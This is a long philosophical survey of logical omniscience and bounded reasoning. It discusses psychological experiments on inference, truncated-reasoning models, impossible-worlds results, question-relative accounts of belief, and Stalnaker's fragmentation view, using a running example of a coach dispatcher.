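Psychologists have tried to measure how hard inferences are for people. Martin Braine, Brian Reiser and Barbara Rumain proposed in 1984 that people have a *mental logic*, a set of rules for drawing inferences from the form of sentences. Lance Rips later developed a similar theory and wrote a computer program, PSYCOP, that implements it. In these theories, people resemble Konolige's agents, except that their time and memory are also limited. How hard they find an inference depends on which rules it requires and how many.

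PSYCOP has a rule for modus ponens but none for modus tollens. Suppose the dispatcher knows that the coach makes a detour if the bridge is shut, and learns that the coach is not making a detour. To conclude that the bridge is not shut, the dispatcher has to reason indirectly:

1. Suppose the bridge is shut.
2. By modus ponens, the coach makes a detour.
3. But it is not making one, so the bridge is not shut.

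Solaki reports the results of a 1979 experiment by Sandra Marcus and Rips, in which people judged whether conclusions followed from premises:

| | "Follows" | Time | "Doesn't follow" | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modus ponens | 98% | 1.9 seconds | 2% | 2.1 seconds |
| Modus tollens | 52% | 2.9 seconds | 48% | 2.2 seconds |

Modus ponens and modus tollens are both valid, but people accepted modus tollens about half as often and took one second longer to do so. Those who rejected modus tollens answered faster than those who accepted it. This is what one would expect if they stopped before completing the indirect argument, although they may instead have understood "if" differently.

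Johnson-Laird (1999) explains in *Deductive Reasoning* that mental logicians could have included a single rule for modus tollens in their theory, but left it out because people find the inference hard. The difference between the two rules is therefore not an independent test of the theory. A better test is whether the theory predicts how people will do on problems that were not used to choose the rules.

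Strannegård, Engström, Rips and colleagues (2013) tried something closer to this in *Reasoning About Truth in First-Order Logic*. Ten computer science students in Gothenburg looked at small networks of three or four coloured nodes and judged whether sentences about them were true, for example that some blue node is connected to every blue node. There were 50 items, 24 of them true. A computer program then searched for the smallest proof of each correct answer, using rules with strict limits on memory. The size of a proof was the total length of its lines.

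Students took longer over items with larger proofs. The correlation between proof size and response time was 0.54 for true sentences and 0.76 for false ones, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. But proof size barely predicted whether students answered correctly. Its correlation with accuracy was −0.24 for true sentences and 0.07 for false ones. Average accuracy was 74% for true sentences and 67% for false ones.

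If people failed mainly because they ran out of steps, larger proofs should have led to more wrong answers. Some mistakes had other causes. A few students thought that *x* and *y* had to refer to different nodes, and false sentences with more negations tended to produce more errors, with a correlation of −0.56. The students also had about a minute per item, which may have been enough for most of the proofs. I would not put much weight on the exact figures, because there were only ten participants and the task involved inspecting a diagram instead of reasoning from premises. The experiment supports the idea that larger proofs take longer, but gives little support to a fixed limit on proof size.

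### Problems with the same logical form

In Peter Wason's selection task, people see four cards like Alice's, marked A, K, 4 and 7. They have to say which cards to turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Most people choose A alone, or A and 4. According to Solaki, fewer than 10% gave the right answer in early versions.

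Mental logic can explain part of this, since the A card calls for modus ponens and the 7 card for modus tollens. But people do much better when the rule is about something like the legal drinking age, even though the logical form is the same. A model that counts only steps would predict the same performance in both cases. Rips's explanation is that the content affects what people remember, not how they reason. Solaki describes evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. People also did better with an unfamiliar rule when it was part of a social contract than when it was part of a descriptive story.

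Ruth Byrne found that an extra premise can make people withdraw a conclusion. People who are told that a student will study late in the library if she has an essay to write, and that she has an essay to write, infer that she will study late. Many no longer infer this when they are also told that she will study late if the library stays open. The conclusion still follows from the original premises in one step. One can reply that the new sentence makes people doubt the first conditional, so it is no longer in their store. This seems right to me, but it means that the modeller has to know how people interpret the premises before counting steps.

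People also accept some invalid arguments because the conclusions sound plausible. For example, from "no addictive things are inexpensive" and "some cigarettes are inexpensive", many infer that some addictive things are not cigarettes. Truncating valid reasoning can explain why people miss a conclusion, but not why they draw one that doesn't follow. This matters less for a theory of knowledge than for a theory of belief, because a conclusion reached by bad reasoning is usually not knowledge even if it is true.

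Finally, people resist some valid one-step inferences. Johnson-Laird gives the example of inferring "Ann is here or Ben is here, or both" from "Ann is here". People without training in logic balk at this step, presumably because the conclusion is less informative than the premise. Several of the models in the previous section treat such steps as taking little or no effort. PSYCOP instead allows rules that could be applied endlessly only when the reasoner is working backwards from a given conclusion. A dispatcher who reasoned like this would not spend the morning deriving sentences about floods and snow, but could still confirm one if a passenger asked.

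### Counting possibilities instead of steps

Johnson-Laird's own explanation of these results is the theory of *mental models*. On this theory, people imagine the situations that fit the premises and check whether the conclusion holds in all of them, without using rules of inference. Each model represents one possibility, and reasoning gets harder as people have to hold more models in mind.

To understand "if the bridge is shut, the coach makes a detour", people start with one explicit model, in which the bridge is shut and the coach makes a detour. They leave the other possibilities implicit. If they learn that the bridge is shut, this one model gives them the conclusion. If they learn that the coach is not making a detour, they have to discard it and work through all three possibilities:

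- the bridge is shut and the coach makes a detour;
- the bridge is open and the coach makes a detour anyway;
- the bridge is open and the coach makes no detour.

Only the last of the three models fits what they have learned, so they conclude that the bridge is open. Modus ponens therefore takes one model and modus tollens takes three, which explains the difference that Rips attributes to proof length.

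The theories also agree that F should be harder for the dispatcher to reach than B. An "or" sentence that allows both halves to be true needs three models, which for the dispatcher are the three combinations that fit the store.

The two accounts make different predictions in other cases. A chain of ten conditionals takes ten uses of modus ponens, but a single model can represent the whole chain. Three unrelated "or" sentences allow 27 combinations, although an argument from them might be short. This is close to the difference between counting steps and counting nested case splits, and experiments should be able to decide between the two accounts.

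The results so far conflict. For one problem with "or" in its premises, Johnson-Laird, Byrne and Walter Schaeken reported in 1992 that about 30% of answers were correct, while mental logicians typically found more than 90%. *Propositional reasoning by mental models?* (1994) describes two experiments that favour mental logic. People routinely drew valid inferences that should have been too difficult according to the mental-models theory, and did not commit fallacies that only this theory predicted.

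Johnson-Laird's side of the dispute offers no more support for omniscience. He argues that as premises accumulate, any system of reasoning will eventually run out of time and memory, and concludes that "Perfect rationality is for the angels." The two theories differ about what the limit applies to, but both support the idea that reasoning is limited.

But the mental-models theory may require more than a limit on classical reasoning. Johnson-Laird and Ragni (2024), in *Reasoning about possibilities*, hold that from "she left or hid" one can correctly infer that it is possible she left and possible she hid. Standard modal logic does not allow this, because the "or" sentence is true if she left and could not have hidden. If people reason as Johnson-Laird and Ragni think, some of their conclusions are not in Cn of their premises, so no truncation of Cn would produce them.

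### What people infer while reading

In most of these experiments, people judge an argument. Someone who answers correctly may have worked out the conclusion only because they were asked about it. Psychologists have studied reading to find out what people infer without being asked.

In *Predicting propositional logic inferences in text comprehension*, Lea, Noveck and colleagues (1990) used three experiments to test whether the 1984 mental-logic theory could account for logical inferences people make as they read. They argue that any complete account of how people understand a text must include some such inferences, and that the theory is a precise starting point for predicting which ones.

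McKoon and Ratcliff (1992) proposed a stricter limit, the minimalist hypothesis. It holds that readers automatically make only inferences that are based on easily available information or needed to make neighbouring sentences fit together. Any further inference depends on the reader's goals. Singer, Graesser and Trabasso (1994) criticized the hypothesis in *Minimal or Global Inference during Reading*, and other researchers have found that readers also make inferences about a character's overall goals when the neighbouring sentences already fit together.

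*Evidence of Accurate Logical Reasoning in Online Sentence Comprehension* (Dąbkowski and Feiman, 2021) reports two more recent experiments that tested whether readers notice logical relations between sentences. In each, 400 people read short stories one line at a time, pressing a key to see the next line. In one story, scientists test a new food on rats. Some readers learned that none of the rats loved the food, and then read a line beginning "Since some of the rats loved the food". They took significantly longer to read this line than readers for whom it followed from what they had just read.

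The second experiment compared conclusions that followed from the story with conclusions that were merely consistent with it. If all of the rats loved the food, then all of the spotted rats did. But if some of the rats loved it, it does not follow that some of the spotted rats did. Readers again slowed down when a line took for granted a conclusion that did not follow. They could not have done this by accepting every change from "rats" to "spotted rats", because that change is valid with "all" but not with "some".

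These results are good evidence that people can make some inferences quickly and accurately without being asked to reason. They fit the view that easy consequences are within people's reach in a way that hard ones are not. But the conclusion was on the screen when readers slowed down or carried on, so the reading times don't show when they drew the inference. Readers may have inferred that all of the spotted rats loved the food when they read about the rats, or only checked it when they came to the line about spotted rats.

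The same difficulty affects any experiment that shows people a conclusion or asks them a question, since either can prompt the inference it is meant to detect. Evidence about what people infer unprompted suggests that they draw only some of the conclusions they easily could. Someone who reads that all of the rats loved the food could infer in one step that all of the male rats did, or all of the old rats, or any other group of them. Readers very probably don't draw all these conclusions while reading. If they nevertheless know them all, they know some of them without having inferred them.

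## What counts against truncated reasoning as an account of actual knowledge?

Someone who reads that all of the rats loved the food seems to know that the male rats did, even if they have not drawn that conclusion. Explaining this by saying that people know whatever follows from their knowledge in one easy step would make them logically omniscient again. Truncated models avoid this result, but only by accepting a drawback, and they face other objections too.

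### The collapse argument

Let *easy closure* be the principle that an agent who knows some sentences also knows any sentence that follows from them in one easy step. In *The Problem of Rational Knowledge*, Jago (2013) explains why the principle is tempting. Jago knows that it is warm this afternoon, and that the washing will dry if it is warm. It would be odd to deny that Jago also knows that the washing will dry. If the meaning of "if" guarantees this, the meanings of "and", "or" and "not" should guarantee the same for the steps that go with them.

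Now take any proof from premises the agent knows, and number its lines from 1 to *m*. Each line is a premise, an obvious logical truth, or a sentence that follows from earlier lines in one easy step. Suppose the agent knows the obvious logical truths. Easy closure then implies that it knows every line:

1. Nothing comes before line 1, so line 1 is a premise or an obvious logical truth. The agent knows it in either case.
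2. Suppose the agent knows lines 1 to *k*. If line *k* + 1 is a premise or an obvious logical truth, the agent knows it. Otherwise it follows in one easy step from lines the agent knows, so by easy closure the agent knows it too.
3. The agent therefore knows line 2, and so line 3, and so on up to line *m*.

The proof can be any length. Easy steps are also enough to prove every first-order consequence, because all the necessary proofs can be built from a few simple rules and a few patterns of obvious truth. An agent that satisfies easy closure therefore knows every first-order consequence of what it knows. Bjerring and Skipper point out that the argument doesn't rely on possible worlds or any other formal theory of belief.

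The argument also works in reverse. If an agent doesn't know the last line of a proof, some line must be the first it doesn't know, and that line follows in one easy step from things it does know. Jago calls such a gap an *epistemic oversight*, and everyone who is not omniscient has at least one.

Easy closure fails in all the truncated models, so the argument does not refute them. Models that limit the number of steps avoid it by counting from the store, not from whatever the agent knows. But counting from the store has an odd result. Suppose that, in one such model, the third dispatcher knows exactly what follows from the store in at most two steps. The dispatcher then knows C ("the coach has to make a detour") and C → (D or E), but not "D or E", which takes one more use of modus ponens. If the dispatcher now writes C on the sheet, "D or E" is one step from the store and F is two, so the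 dispatcher knows both. But in the model the dispatcher already knew C, and it is hard to see how writing down something you already know could tell you whether the coach will be late.

Some weaker closure principles do not collapse into full logical consequence. *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions* (2023) treats beliefs as answers to questions and proposes that they are closed under *parthood*. One answer is part of another if it follows from that answer and answers a smaller question. If the dispatcher believes that the river is in flood and the bridge is shut, the dispatcher also believes that the bridge is shut. Each such step leads to a smaller question, so no number of steps yields all of Cn. But the principle only extracts parts of beliefs the agent already has, so it does not explain how someone who holds A and A → B as separate beliefs gets to B.

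### Bjerring's result about impossible worlds

Another way to represent limited reasoning is to let the agent leave some impossible worlds open. Ideally, these would include only worlds whose contradictions are hard to find. A competent reasoner may not notice that a complicated story is inconsistent, but will immediately reject one in which it is raining and not raining. Bjerring, in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience*, proves that the impossible worlds cannot be restricted in this way if the worlds are complete.

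A world here is the set of sentences true at it. It is complete if, for every sentence, it contains either that sentence or its negation. Bjerring calls a world *blatantly* impossible if one can derive an explicit contradiction, *p* and not-*p*, from its sentences with at most one use of a rule. The rules include modus ponens and one that derives *p* and not-*q* from "not (*p* → *q*)". It follows that every complete impossible world is blatantly impossible.

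For the proof, suppose that all sentences are built with "not" and "→", which are enough to define "and" and "or". A set of such sentences is consistent if it meets two conditions:

- It contains not-*p* if and only if it does not contain *p*.
- It contains *p* → *q* if and only if it lacks *p* or contains *q*.

An impossible world must break one of these conditions, and a complete world can do so in only three ways:

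1. It contains both *p* and not-*p*, which is already an explicit contradiction.
2. It contains *p* → *q* and *p* but lacks *q*. Since it is complete, it contains not-*q*. Modus ponens gives *q*, which contradicts this.
3. It lacks *p* → *q*, although it lacks *p* or contains *q*. Since it is complete, it contains "not (*p* → *q*)", along with either not-*p* or *q*. The rule for negated conditionals gives both *p* and not-*q*, and one of them contradicts what is there.

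The dispatcher's store shows how this happens. Suppose we try to describe a complete world in which the six stored sentences are true but the coach is on time. The world must contain B or not-B, and not-B would immediately contradict what follows from A and A → B, so we choose B. For the same reason we choose C, and then "D or E". Adding D conflicts with D → F and not-F, and adding E conflicts with E → F and not-F. If we add neither, the world contains not-D and not-E, which conflict with "D or E". Because a complete description has to settle every intermediate question, any contradiction in it can be derived in a few steps.

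An agent that rules out every blatantly impossible world has only possible worlds left, which makes it logically omniscient. If it leaves some blatantly impossible worlds open, it may miss even the simplest inferences.

Incomplete worlds might avoid the problem. A world that contains only the six stored sentences and not-F leaves B undecided, and deriving a contradiction from it takes four steps with the third dispatcher's rules. But Bjerring doubts that this solves the problem. Suppose a world contains "*p* and *q*" but leaves *p* undecided. A reasoner who knows the conjunction can easily tell that *p* is true, so they have a reason to rule out this world too. If we require incomplete worlds to contain everything that follows from them in one easy step, the collapse argument applies to the worlds themselves, and they end up containing all their consequences.

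Bjerring and Skipper therefore allow worlds where even easy inferences fail, and represent the agent's competence by the steps of reasoning it can take. On their account, competent agents can still overlook things.

### Jago's reply

Jago agrees that everyone has oversights, but argues that we can never rationally say that a particular sentence is one. The reason resembles the sorites paradox. If a guest at a party takes three sweets, that is not greedy, and if they take a thousand, it is. There must be a largest number that is clearly not greedy, but nobody can say what it is. Similarly, a proof may start from lines the agent clearly knows and end with one it clearly doesn't. There must be a point in the proof where the agent stops knowing the lines, but on Jago's view it is always indeterminate where.

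Jago supports this with a model that ranks impossible worlds by how hard it is to expose their contradictions. A world's rank is the size of the smallest proof that it is impossible. The agent can leave a world open only if its rank is high enough, and it is vague how high that is. For any exact cut-off, *q* is a trivial consequence of some premises if no world above the cut-off makes the premises true and *q* false. Such a world may leave *q* undecided. The lowest cut-off at which an inference becomes trivial gives a measure of its difficulty:

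| Inference | Lowest cut-off |
| --- | --- |
| From "*p* and *q*" to *p* | 2 |
| Modus ponens | 3 |
| From "*p* or *q*" and not-*p* to *q* | 4 |
| Modus tollens | 5 |
| From "not (*p* and *q*)" to "not-*p* or not-*q*" | 7 |

Modus ponens is easier than modus tollens on this measure, as it was for the people Marcus and Rips tested. But Jago means the measure to reflect what rationality requires, not what people find difficult. As with a limit on steps, a conclusion can be two trivial steps from the premises without being a trivial consequence of them, so the collapse argument fails. Jago proves that if an agent determinately knows some premises, and *q* is a trivial consequence of them, it is never determinate that the agent doesn't know *q*.

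Bjerring and Skipper raise several objections. In one, a simple machine believes *p*₁ and a long chain of conditionals, *p*₁ → *p*₂, *p*₂ → *p*₃ and so on, and can use modus ponens only once. The only trivial consequence of its beliefs is *p*₂. Since the machine is not omniscient, it must have an oversight, so we can say for certain that the oversight is *p*₂. Bjerring and Skipper also ask how indeterminacy could explain why competent people immediately answer "yes" when asked about an easy consequence. If someone answers "yes" to each easy consequence in turn, we seem to have good reason to think they believe all of them, even though we know that at least one was missing.

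This last point is the most damaging, because Jago relies on a similar test. Jago says that people implicitly believe many things they have never considered, such as that the world won't end before next week. According to Jago, a good though fallible sign of such a belief is that they would agree if asked. But the test's result depends on which questions come first, as with Parikh's agent, who could reach a distant conclusion only through easier questions.

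Jago's reply still explains well why easy closure seems true. To think of a counterexample, we have to pick a particular easy consequence, and considering it makes it hard to imagine not knowing it. But the reply fits ordinary talk about knowledge better than it fits models of truncated reasoning, most of which have an exact limit. If a machine has a known limit, or a dispatcher writes down each step, anyone can see where the reasoning stopped.

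### Where to draw the line

Stalnaker uses arithmetic to illustrate how hard it is to set the limit. Most adults can say at once that 6 × 4 is 24. They need a moment for 47 × 100, though the rule is simple. With pencil and paper they could also find the prime factors of 75,563, which are 19, 41 and 97, but trying the primes in order takes fourteen divisions. All three answers follow from arithmetic these people already know, and the effort increases gradually. If they know the first answer now but not the third, it is hard to say where in between knowledge stops.

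Counting steps does not give a neutral answer because, as Ho points out in *Logical omniscience vs. logical ignorance*, the length of a proof depends on the system it is written in. The third dispatcher gets from the store to F in four steps. The second dispatcher, who has a long conditional in place of the rule for reasoning by cases, needs six. If the limit were five steps, the third would know that the coach will be late and the second would not, although both use perfectly good methods. Ho also considers measuring obviousness by how deeply a sentence nests "knows that" or by whether a proof uses only parts of its premises, but both measures count some theorems as obvious that are far from it.

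Stalnaker replies that context can set the limit. We can call people tall without an exact cutoff, and a basketball player has to be taller than a child to count as tall. Likewise, someone who needs ten seconds to work out 47 × 12 may count as knowing the answer in a shop but not in a quiz with a five-second buzzer.

This reply is reasonable as long as there is only one scale. Context then only has to fix a point on it, and the modeller can leave the number open, as Ho does by attaching a time to the operator. The modeller can also avoid an arbitrary choice by measuring the limit of a particular agent, such as a machine that shuts down after a minute. But the reply depends on each piece of information having a definite place on the scale, and Stalnaker's next example casts doubt on that.

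### The same answer to a hard question and an easy one

"What are the prime factors of 1591?" is a hard question for most people. If they try the primes in order, they have to rule out eleven primes before they get to 37. "Are they 37 and 43?" is much easier, because it takes only one multiplication and a quick check that both numbers are prime. Yet the correct answer to both questions is that the prime factors of 1591 are 37 and 43.

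Stalnaker considers a machine whose only job is to answer questions. We might say that it knows whatever it can tell us within a certain time. But the amount of searching and calculating it must do depends on the question, so the same information may be easy to get with one question and hard to get with another. Suppose the machine has enough time for one multiplication but not for a dozen divisions. It can then answer "Are 37 and 43 the prime factors of 1591?" but not "What are the prime factors of 1591?", so whether it counts as knowing the factors depends on which question we ask.

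This is worse than the problem of arbitrary limits because moving the limit doesn't solve it. Any limit that falls between the difficulty of the two questions leads to conflicting verdicts about the same piece of information. Dividing information more finely, as sentence-based theories do, doesn't help either, because the same sentence answers both questions.

Most truncated models measure how hard it is to check an answer and leave out the work of finding it. The shortest derivation of "the prime factors of 1591 are 37 and 43" has the same number of steps whether the agent was asked to confirm those factors or to find them, and that number does not include the search. Ho's operator describes an agent that is trying to establish a given sentence, so the agent already has a candidate answer. The algorithms that Halpern and Pucella describe only assess given sentences, so one cannot ask them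 what the factors are. The tests used by Jago and by Bjerring and Skipper have the same bias, since they depend on whether a person would say "yes". By that standard, people know the prime factors of many numbers that they would not know how to factorize quickly.

A defender of these models could say that finding an answer and checking one are different abilities, and that the models describe only checking. This reply is consistent, but it gives up much of what people want from an account of knowledge. For example, a dispatcher who could confirm the right route if someone suggested it, but cannot think of it, cannot tell a driver which way to go.

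The alternative is to treat knowledge as a relation between an agent, a question and an answer. *The Role of Questions, Circumstances, and Algorithms in Belief*, by Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal, examines theories that treat belief this way. These theories represent a question as a division of the possible worlds into groups, one for each complete answer. Suppose Chip's debit card has the security code 107. "What is the code?" groups worlds by their code, while "Is the code prime?" divides them into only two groups. Chip can believe that the code is 107 relative to the first question without believing that it is prime relative to the second.

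But Kipper and colleagues show that omniscience returns within each question. "The code is prime" is also a partial answer to "What is the code?", and it follows from "the code is 107". On these theories, Chip therefore believes, relative to that question, that the code is prime, even if he has never thought about whether 107 is prime. Stalnaker's example is a bigger problem for them. The prime factors of 1591 are the same in every possible world, so both questions about them put all the worlds into a single group. The theories therefore treat the two as one question and cannot explain why one is harder than the other.

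The theories explain an agent's limits by the effort of making fine distinctions between possibilities, but Kipper and colleagues argue that this is often the wrong explanation. Specifying a position on a chessboard takes about 133 yes-or-no distinctions, while saying whether there is a forced checkmate takes only one. Yet a competent player can see the position at a glance and may never work out whether there is a forced checkmate, because of the time the calculation takes. *Question-relative knowledge for minimally rational agents* (2024) combines questions with impossible worlds, which allows distinctions that possible worlds cannot make. That could separate the two questions about 1591, but one would still have to say which impossible worlds a competent agent leaves open.

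### Information for moving and information for talking

Stalnaker's machine only answers questions, whereas people also use information to act. A strong chess player may look at a position and quickly choose the only move that wins, but be unable to say what makes it better than the others. She can use information about the position to choose a move but not to answer a question about it, so we underestimate what she knows if we judge it by her answers, and credit her with things she couldn't tell us if we judge it by her moves.

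Some of her skill may be a capacity and not knowledge of any fact. But if her choice of move changes in the right way whenever the position changes, she must be registering something about the board. A theory that ties knowledge to action has little reason to ignore what she registers just because she can't put it into words.

Kipper and colleagues respond by treating answers as one kind of action. On their account, to believe something is to be disposed to act on it in the circumstances normal for that belief. They represent a decision as a set of options and a time limit. The agent's algorithm either picks an option within that limit or does nothing. An option is bad given some information if, were that information correct, another option would never turn out worse and would sometimes turn out better. The agent believes *p* if, in the circumstances normal for that belief, its algorithm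 never picks an option that is bad given the information associated with *p*.

This handles Stalnaker's last two examples. The circumstances for one belief may include choosing a move, while those for another include answering a question aloud. Chip may recognize his security code in a multiple-choice list but be unable to produce it given a blank space, or remember it at home but not with loud music playing. The account also explains why beliefs often come together without any rule of closure. Most people check whether 294 is divisible by 6 by checking whether it is divisible by 2 and by 3, so they arrive at both beliefs by the same method. Someone who had memorized a list of multiples of 6 might believe that 294 is divisible by 6 without believing that it is divisible by 2 and by 3. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, also make what an agent has available depend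 on the conditions under which it chooses, but by dividing its state of mind into fragments.

The account keeps truncated reasoning, since the algorithm has to finish in time, but gives up the idea that there is a single set of things an agent knows. It also depends heavily on context. Suppose a bank clerk asks Chip for the code. "107" is the best reply if the clerk is honest, but not if the clerk is a thief, and the fact that the code is 107 doesn't settle whether the clerk is honest. Kipper and colleagues therefore let context both add background information to the belief and determine which circumstances are normal. Until someone specifies both, the account makes few predictions about what Chip will do or what he believes.

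### Knowledge now or knowledge soon

Even if we could settle on a limit, a question and a task, a truncated model would describe what the agent would conclude after a little work. This seems to be what the agent could soon know. If full consequence is what an agent could know with unlimited time, then consequence within two steps is what it could know with time for two steps. In both cases, the agent may not have reached the conclusions yet.

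Some definitions move openly from "could soon know" to "knows". *Non-Ideal Epistemic Spaces* (Bjerring 2010) calls a proposition epistemically necessary for an agent if the agent can easily come to know it from what it already knows. The thesis also uses the standard framework, on which an agent knows whatever is epistemically necessary for it. Together, these imply that agents already know whatever they can easily come to know.

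According to the later paper on impossible worlds, a moderately ideal agent never fails to know what it can infer in one step from what it already knows. Bjerring adds that such an agent, if it knows "(*p* and *q*) and *r*", must know *r* but may fail to know *p*, which is two steps away. "Already knows" must therefore refer only to an initial stock of knowledge, while "know" covers both that stock and whatever is one step away from it. Otherwise the agent would have to know *p*, because it also knows "*p* and *q*", and *p* is one step from that. Bjerring justifies this by stretching the moment at which the agent knows something to include the short time it takes to apply a rule. Every conclusion the agent could reach in that time then counts as present knowledge, whether or not the agent reaches it.

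Ho's criticism of weakened logics supports the same objection. These logics assume that an agent always explicitly knows the obvious consequences of what it knows, though not all the others. Ho replies that even a very weak rule may be too strong for some agents. Rules that look harmless separately can also form a powerful system together, and a sentence that one can derive only with a powerful system is hardly explicit knowledge. Ho prefers to let agents use all the rules but limit how often they apply them. Ho's timed operator then describes what agents could find out in a given time, which may be more than they know now.

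Supporters of truncated reasoning can reply that ordinary speakers don't draw this distinction when the gap is small. If the dispatcher knows that the river is in flood and that floods shut the bridge, most of us would readily say that the dispatcher knows the bridge is shut. People can also take longer to recall a name than to make an easy inference, and we still say they knew the name all along. So knowing something doesn't always require being able to produce it without delay.

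The reply shows that a short delay is compatible with knowledge, but not that the length of the delay is what matters. Suppose one dispatcher worked out this morning that the bridge is shut, and another has all the same premises but hasn't thought about the bridge. Both would answer at once if asked. If nobody asks, the first may still recall the conclusion when a driver picks up the keys, while the second would first have to put two facts together, and there may be nothing to prompt that. When the limit on reasoning is low, this difference is small enough to ignore for many purposes, such as predicting what a competent colleague will say, but it becomes hard to ignore as the limit rises. Nobody would say that a person already knows the prime factors of 75,563 because they could find them in five minutes.

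### How far the objections reach

If all the basic rules count as easy, every truncated model that avoids omniscience has to allow people to miss some easy consequences. The sentence-storage view has them miss many more, so this is no reason to prefer that view. The charge that the limit is arbitrary applies only to models in which someone has to choose a number of steps, a budget or a level, not to a model of a particular machine whose speed and deadline we can measure.

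The problem with questions affects any model that assigns a difficulty to a sentence without considering how the agent came to be thinking about it, including step counting, rule costs, belief levels and Ho's timed operator. Algorithmic models avoid the problem only if the algorithm can take different questions, and they handle the chess example only if the algorithm can also choose actions. Even with both abilities, the details may be wrong. In *Idle Questions* (2024), Kipper and colleagues object that one recent question-based theory ties belief too rigidly to action.

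The objection about what an agent could soon know applies to every model that counts a conclusion as known before the agent has drawn it. Belief levels do this, and so do algorithmic models if the agent need not have run the algorithm. The models of Ho, Solaki, and Bjerring and Skipper do not, because the agent knows or believes a conclusion only after doing the reasoning. But in those models, the limit on reasoning restricts only what the agent can come to know. What it knows now depends on which sentences it holds or which worlds it has ruled out. Truncated reasoning is therefore a better account of what an agent could know by a deadline than of what it already knows.

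## Could an agent already know the consequences and only fail to reach them?

An alternative to both truncated reasoning and the knowability reading is to take Hintikka's model literally. On this view, a dispatcher who has not yet worked out that the coach will be late already knows it, and the apparent ignorance has some other source. The best-known defender of this view is Robert Stalnaker, the critic of stored sentences. Soysal's *A Metalinguistic and Computational Approach to the Problem of Mathematical Omniscience* quotes his remark that deduction seems to give us "information which, in some sense, one has had all along".

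### Belief as a state that tracks the world

Stalnaker starts from what beliefs do and leaves open how the brain stores them. As Soysal sets out his account, an agent believes P if and only if:

- it is in a state that carries the information that P under normal conditions, meaning that under those conditions it would be in this state only if P;
- it is disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy its desires in a world where P and its other beliefs are true.

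The first condition treats a believer rather like a flood gauge. If a gauge's needle enters the red zone only when the river is above three metres, it also enters the red zone only when the river is above two metres, because any river above three metres is also above two. This requires no inference. In general, if P entails Q, a state that occurs only when P is true also occurs only when Q is true.

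The second condition gives the same result. Suppose the dispatcher is disposed to act in ways that would work out well if the six stored sentences were true. The coach is late in every world where they are all true, so the same actions would work out well in worlds where they are true and the coach is late. The dispatcher therefore already meets the condition for believing F. If the dispatcher doesn't respond to the delay, for example by holding the connecting bus, the account implies that the six sentences were not all guiding the dispatcher's actions together.

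If this is what belief is, two sentences that are true in the same possible worlds do not differ in anything an agent could track or act on. So it is natural to identify the content of a belief with the set of possible worlds in which it is true. A necessary truth is true in every possible world, so learning it rules none out. On this view, "2 + 2 = 4" and Fermat's Last Theorem have the same content, and everyone believes that content.

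*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* points out, following Daniel Greco, that this result does not depend on such a coarse idea of content, because the condition about action leads to closure whatever one takes contents to be.

### Which fact does the sentence express?

If everyone knows the one necessary truth, people who seem ignorant of some mathematics must be ignorant of something else. Stalnaker says they don't know which fact a sentence expresses. In Schwarz's example, someone walking around in a T-shirt says they don't know whether it is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit. They are confident that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius, which is the same temperature, so they lack knowledge of the Fahrenheit scale, not of the weather.

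Stalnaker extends this to people who understand all the words. In Soysal's example, Ola does not seem to know that 5,801 is prime. On the metalinguistic account, her ignorance is about the sentence "5,801 is prime". She doesn't know that it expresses the necessary truth. That is a contingent fact, because people could have used the same marks to mean something else. Each sentence has its own fact of this kind, so Ola can know that "2 + 2 = 4" expresses the necessary truth without knowing that "5,801 is prime" does.

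But mathematicians do not seem to be studying sentences. In *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, Bjerring and Tang (2023) report an objection by Hartry Field. One person believes that a ruler and compass are enough to trisect a 60-degree angle, and another believes that a certain map needs more than four colours. Neither belief is true in any possible world, so they have the same content. But the first person will reach for a compass and the second for coloured pencils, and Field doubts that their attitudes to sentences can explain the difference. Soysal is more sympathetic to the account. If mathematical truths follow from the rules that give mathematical words their meaning, then working out what follows from the axioms is a way to learn which sentences express the necessary truth.

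A more serious problem is that the account does not get rid of omniscience. Suppose Ola knows that each axiom of some system expresses a necessary truth, and that the system's rules lead from such sentences only to other such sentences. It follows that every theorem expresses a necessary truth. If Ola's knowledge is closed under consequence, she knows this about every theorem. Stalnaker raised the problem himself and wrote about his own case, "But of course I know no such thing."

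The account is also little help with the dispatcher, because F is a contingent fact about a coach. One could explain what the dispatcher says by supposing that the dispatcher knows F but doesn't realize that the words "the coach arrives late" express something true. This would not explain why a dispatcher who hasn't done the reasoning also fails to hold the connecting bus.

### Information in separate bodies

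Stalnaker therefore adds that a person's beliefs may fall into separate fragments. Each fragment is a set of possible worlds, so each is closed under consequence, but different fragments guide different activities.

Suppose the dispatcher writes "in flood" in the river log every morning, and passes a safety test every spring by answering that a flood shuts the bridge. One fragment guides the log and the other guides the test. They treat the four combinations of river and bridge as follows:

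| | Flood, bridge shut | Flood, bridge open | No flood, bridge shut | No flood, bridge open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log fragment | possible | possible | ruled out | ruled out |
| Test fragment | possible | ruled out | possible | possible |
| Both combined | possible | ruled out | ruled out | ruled out |

The log fragment and the test fragment each allow a world where the bridge is open, so neither includes the belief that the bridge is shut. The dispatcher can combine them without any new information from outside. Keeping only the worlds that both fragments allow leaves a single world, in which the bridge is shut. For Stalnaker, deducing that the bridge is shut consists in combining the fragments so that one body of information guides both activities.

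Within each fragment, however, the dispatcher reasons perfectly. "If the bridge is open, the river is not in flood" is true in every world of the test fragment, so the dispatcher believes it without effort, even though people generally find modus tollens harder than modus ponens.

Fragments can also contradict each other. David Lewis wrote in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982) that he used to think Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east-west, the nearby railway ran roughly north-south, and the two were roughly parallel. By his account, one fragment contained the first and third beliefs, another contained the second and third, and no fragment contained all three. No possible world fits both fragments, so he could not simply combine them. When he noticed the conflict, he concluded that both ran from northeast to southwest.

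Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, compare memory to a phone book, which makes it easy to find a number from a name but not a name from a number. Hackers in the early 1980s prized "reverse" phone books, which listed the same entries by number. Similarly, a man named Jack cannot say who lives in apartment 23-H, but when someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he answers at once that she is the person in 23-H. Elga and Rayo describe such a person with an *access table*, which lists what information is available in each kind of situation. They don't require the person to have stored the information explicitly. They borrow Parikh's comparison to customers who want a book quickly and don't care whether the seller has it in a warehouse or prints it on demand.

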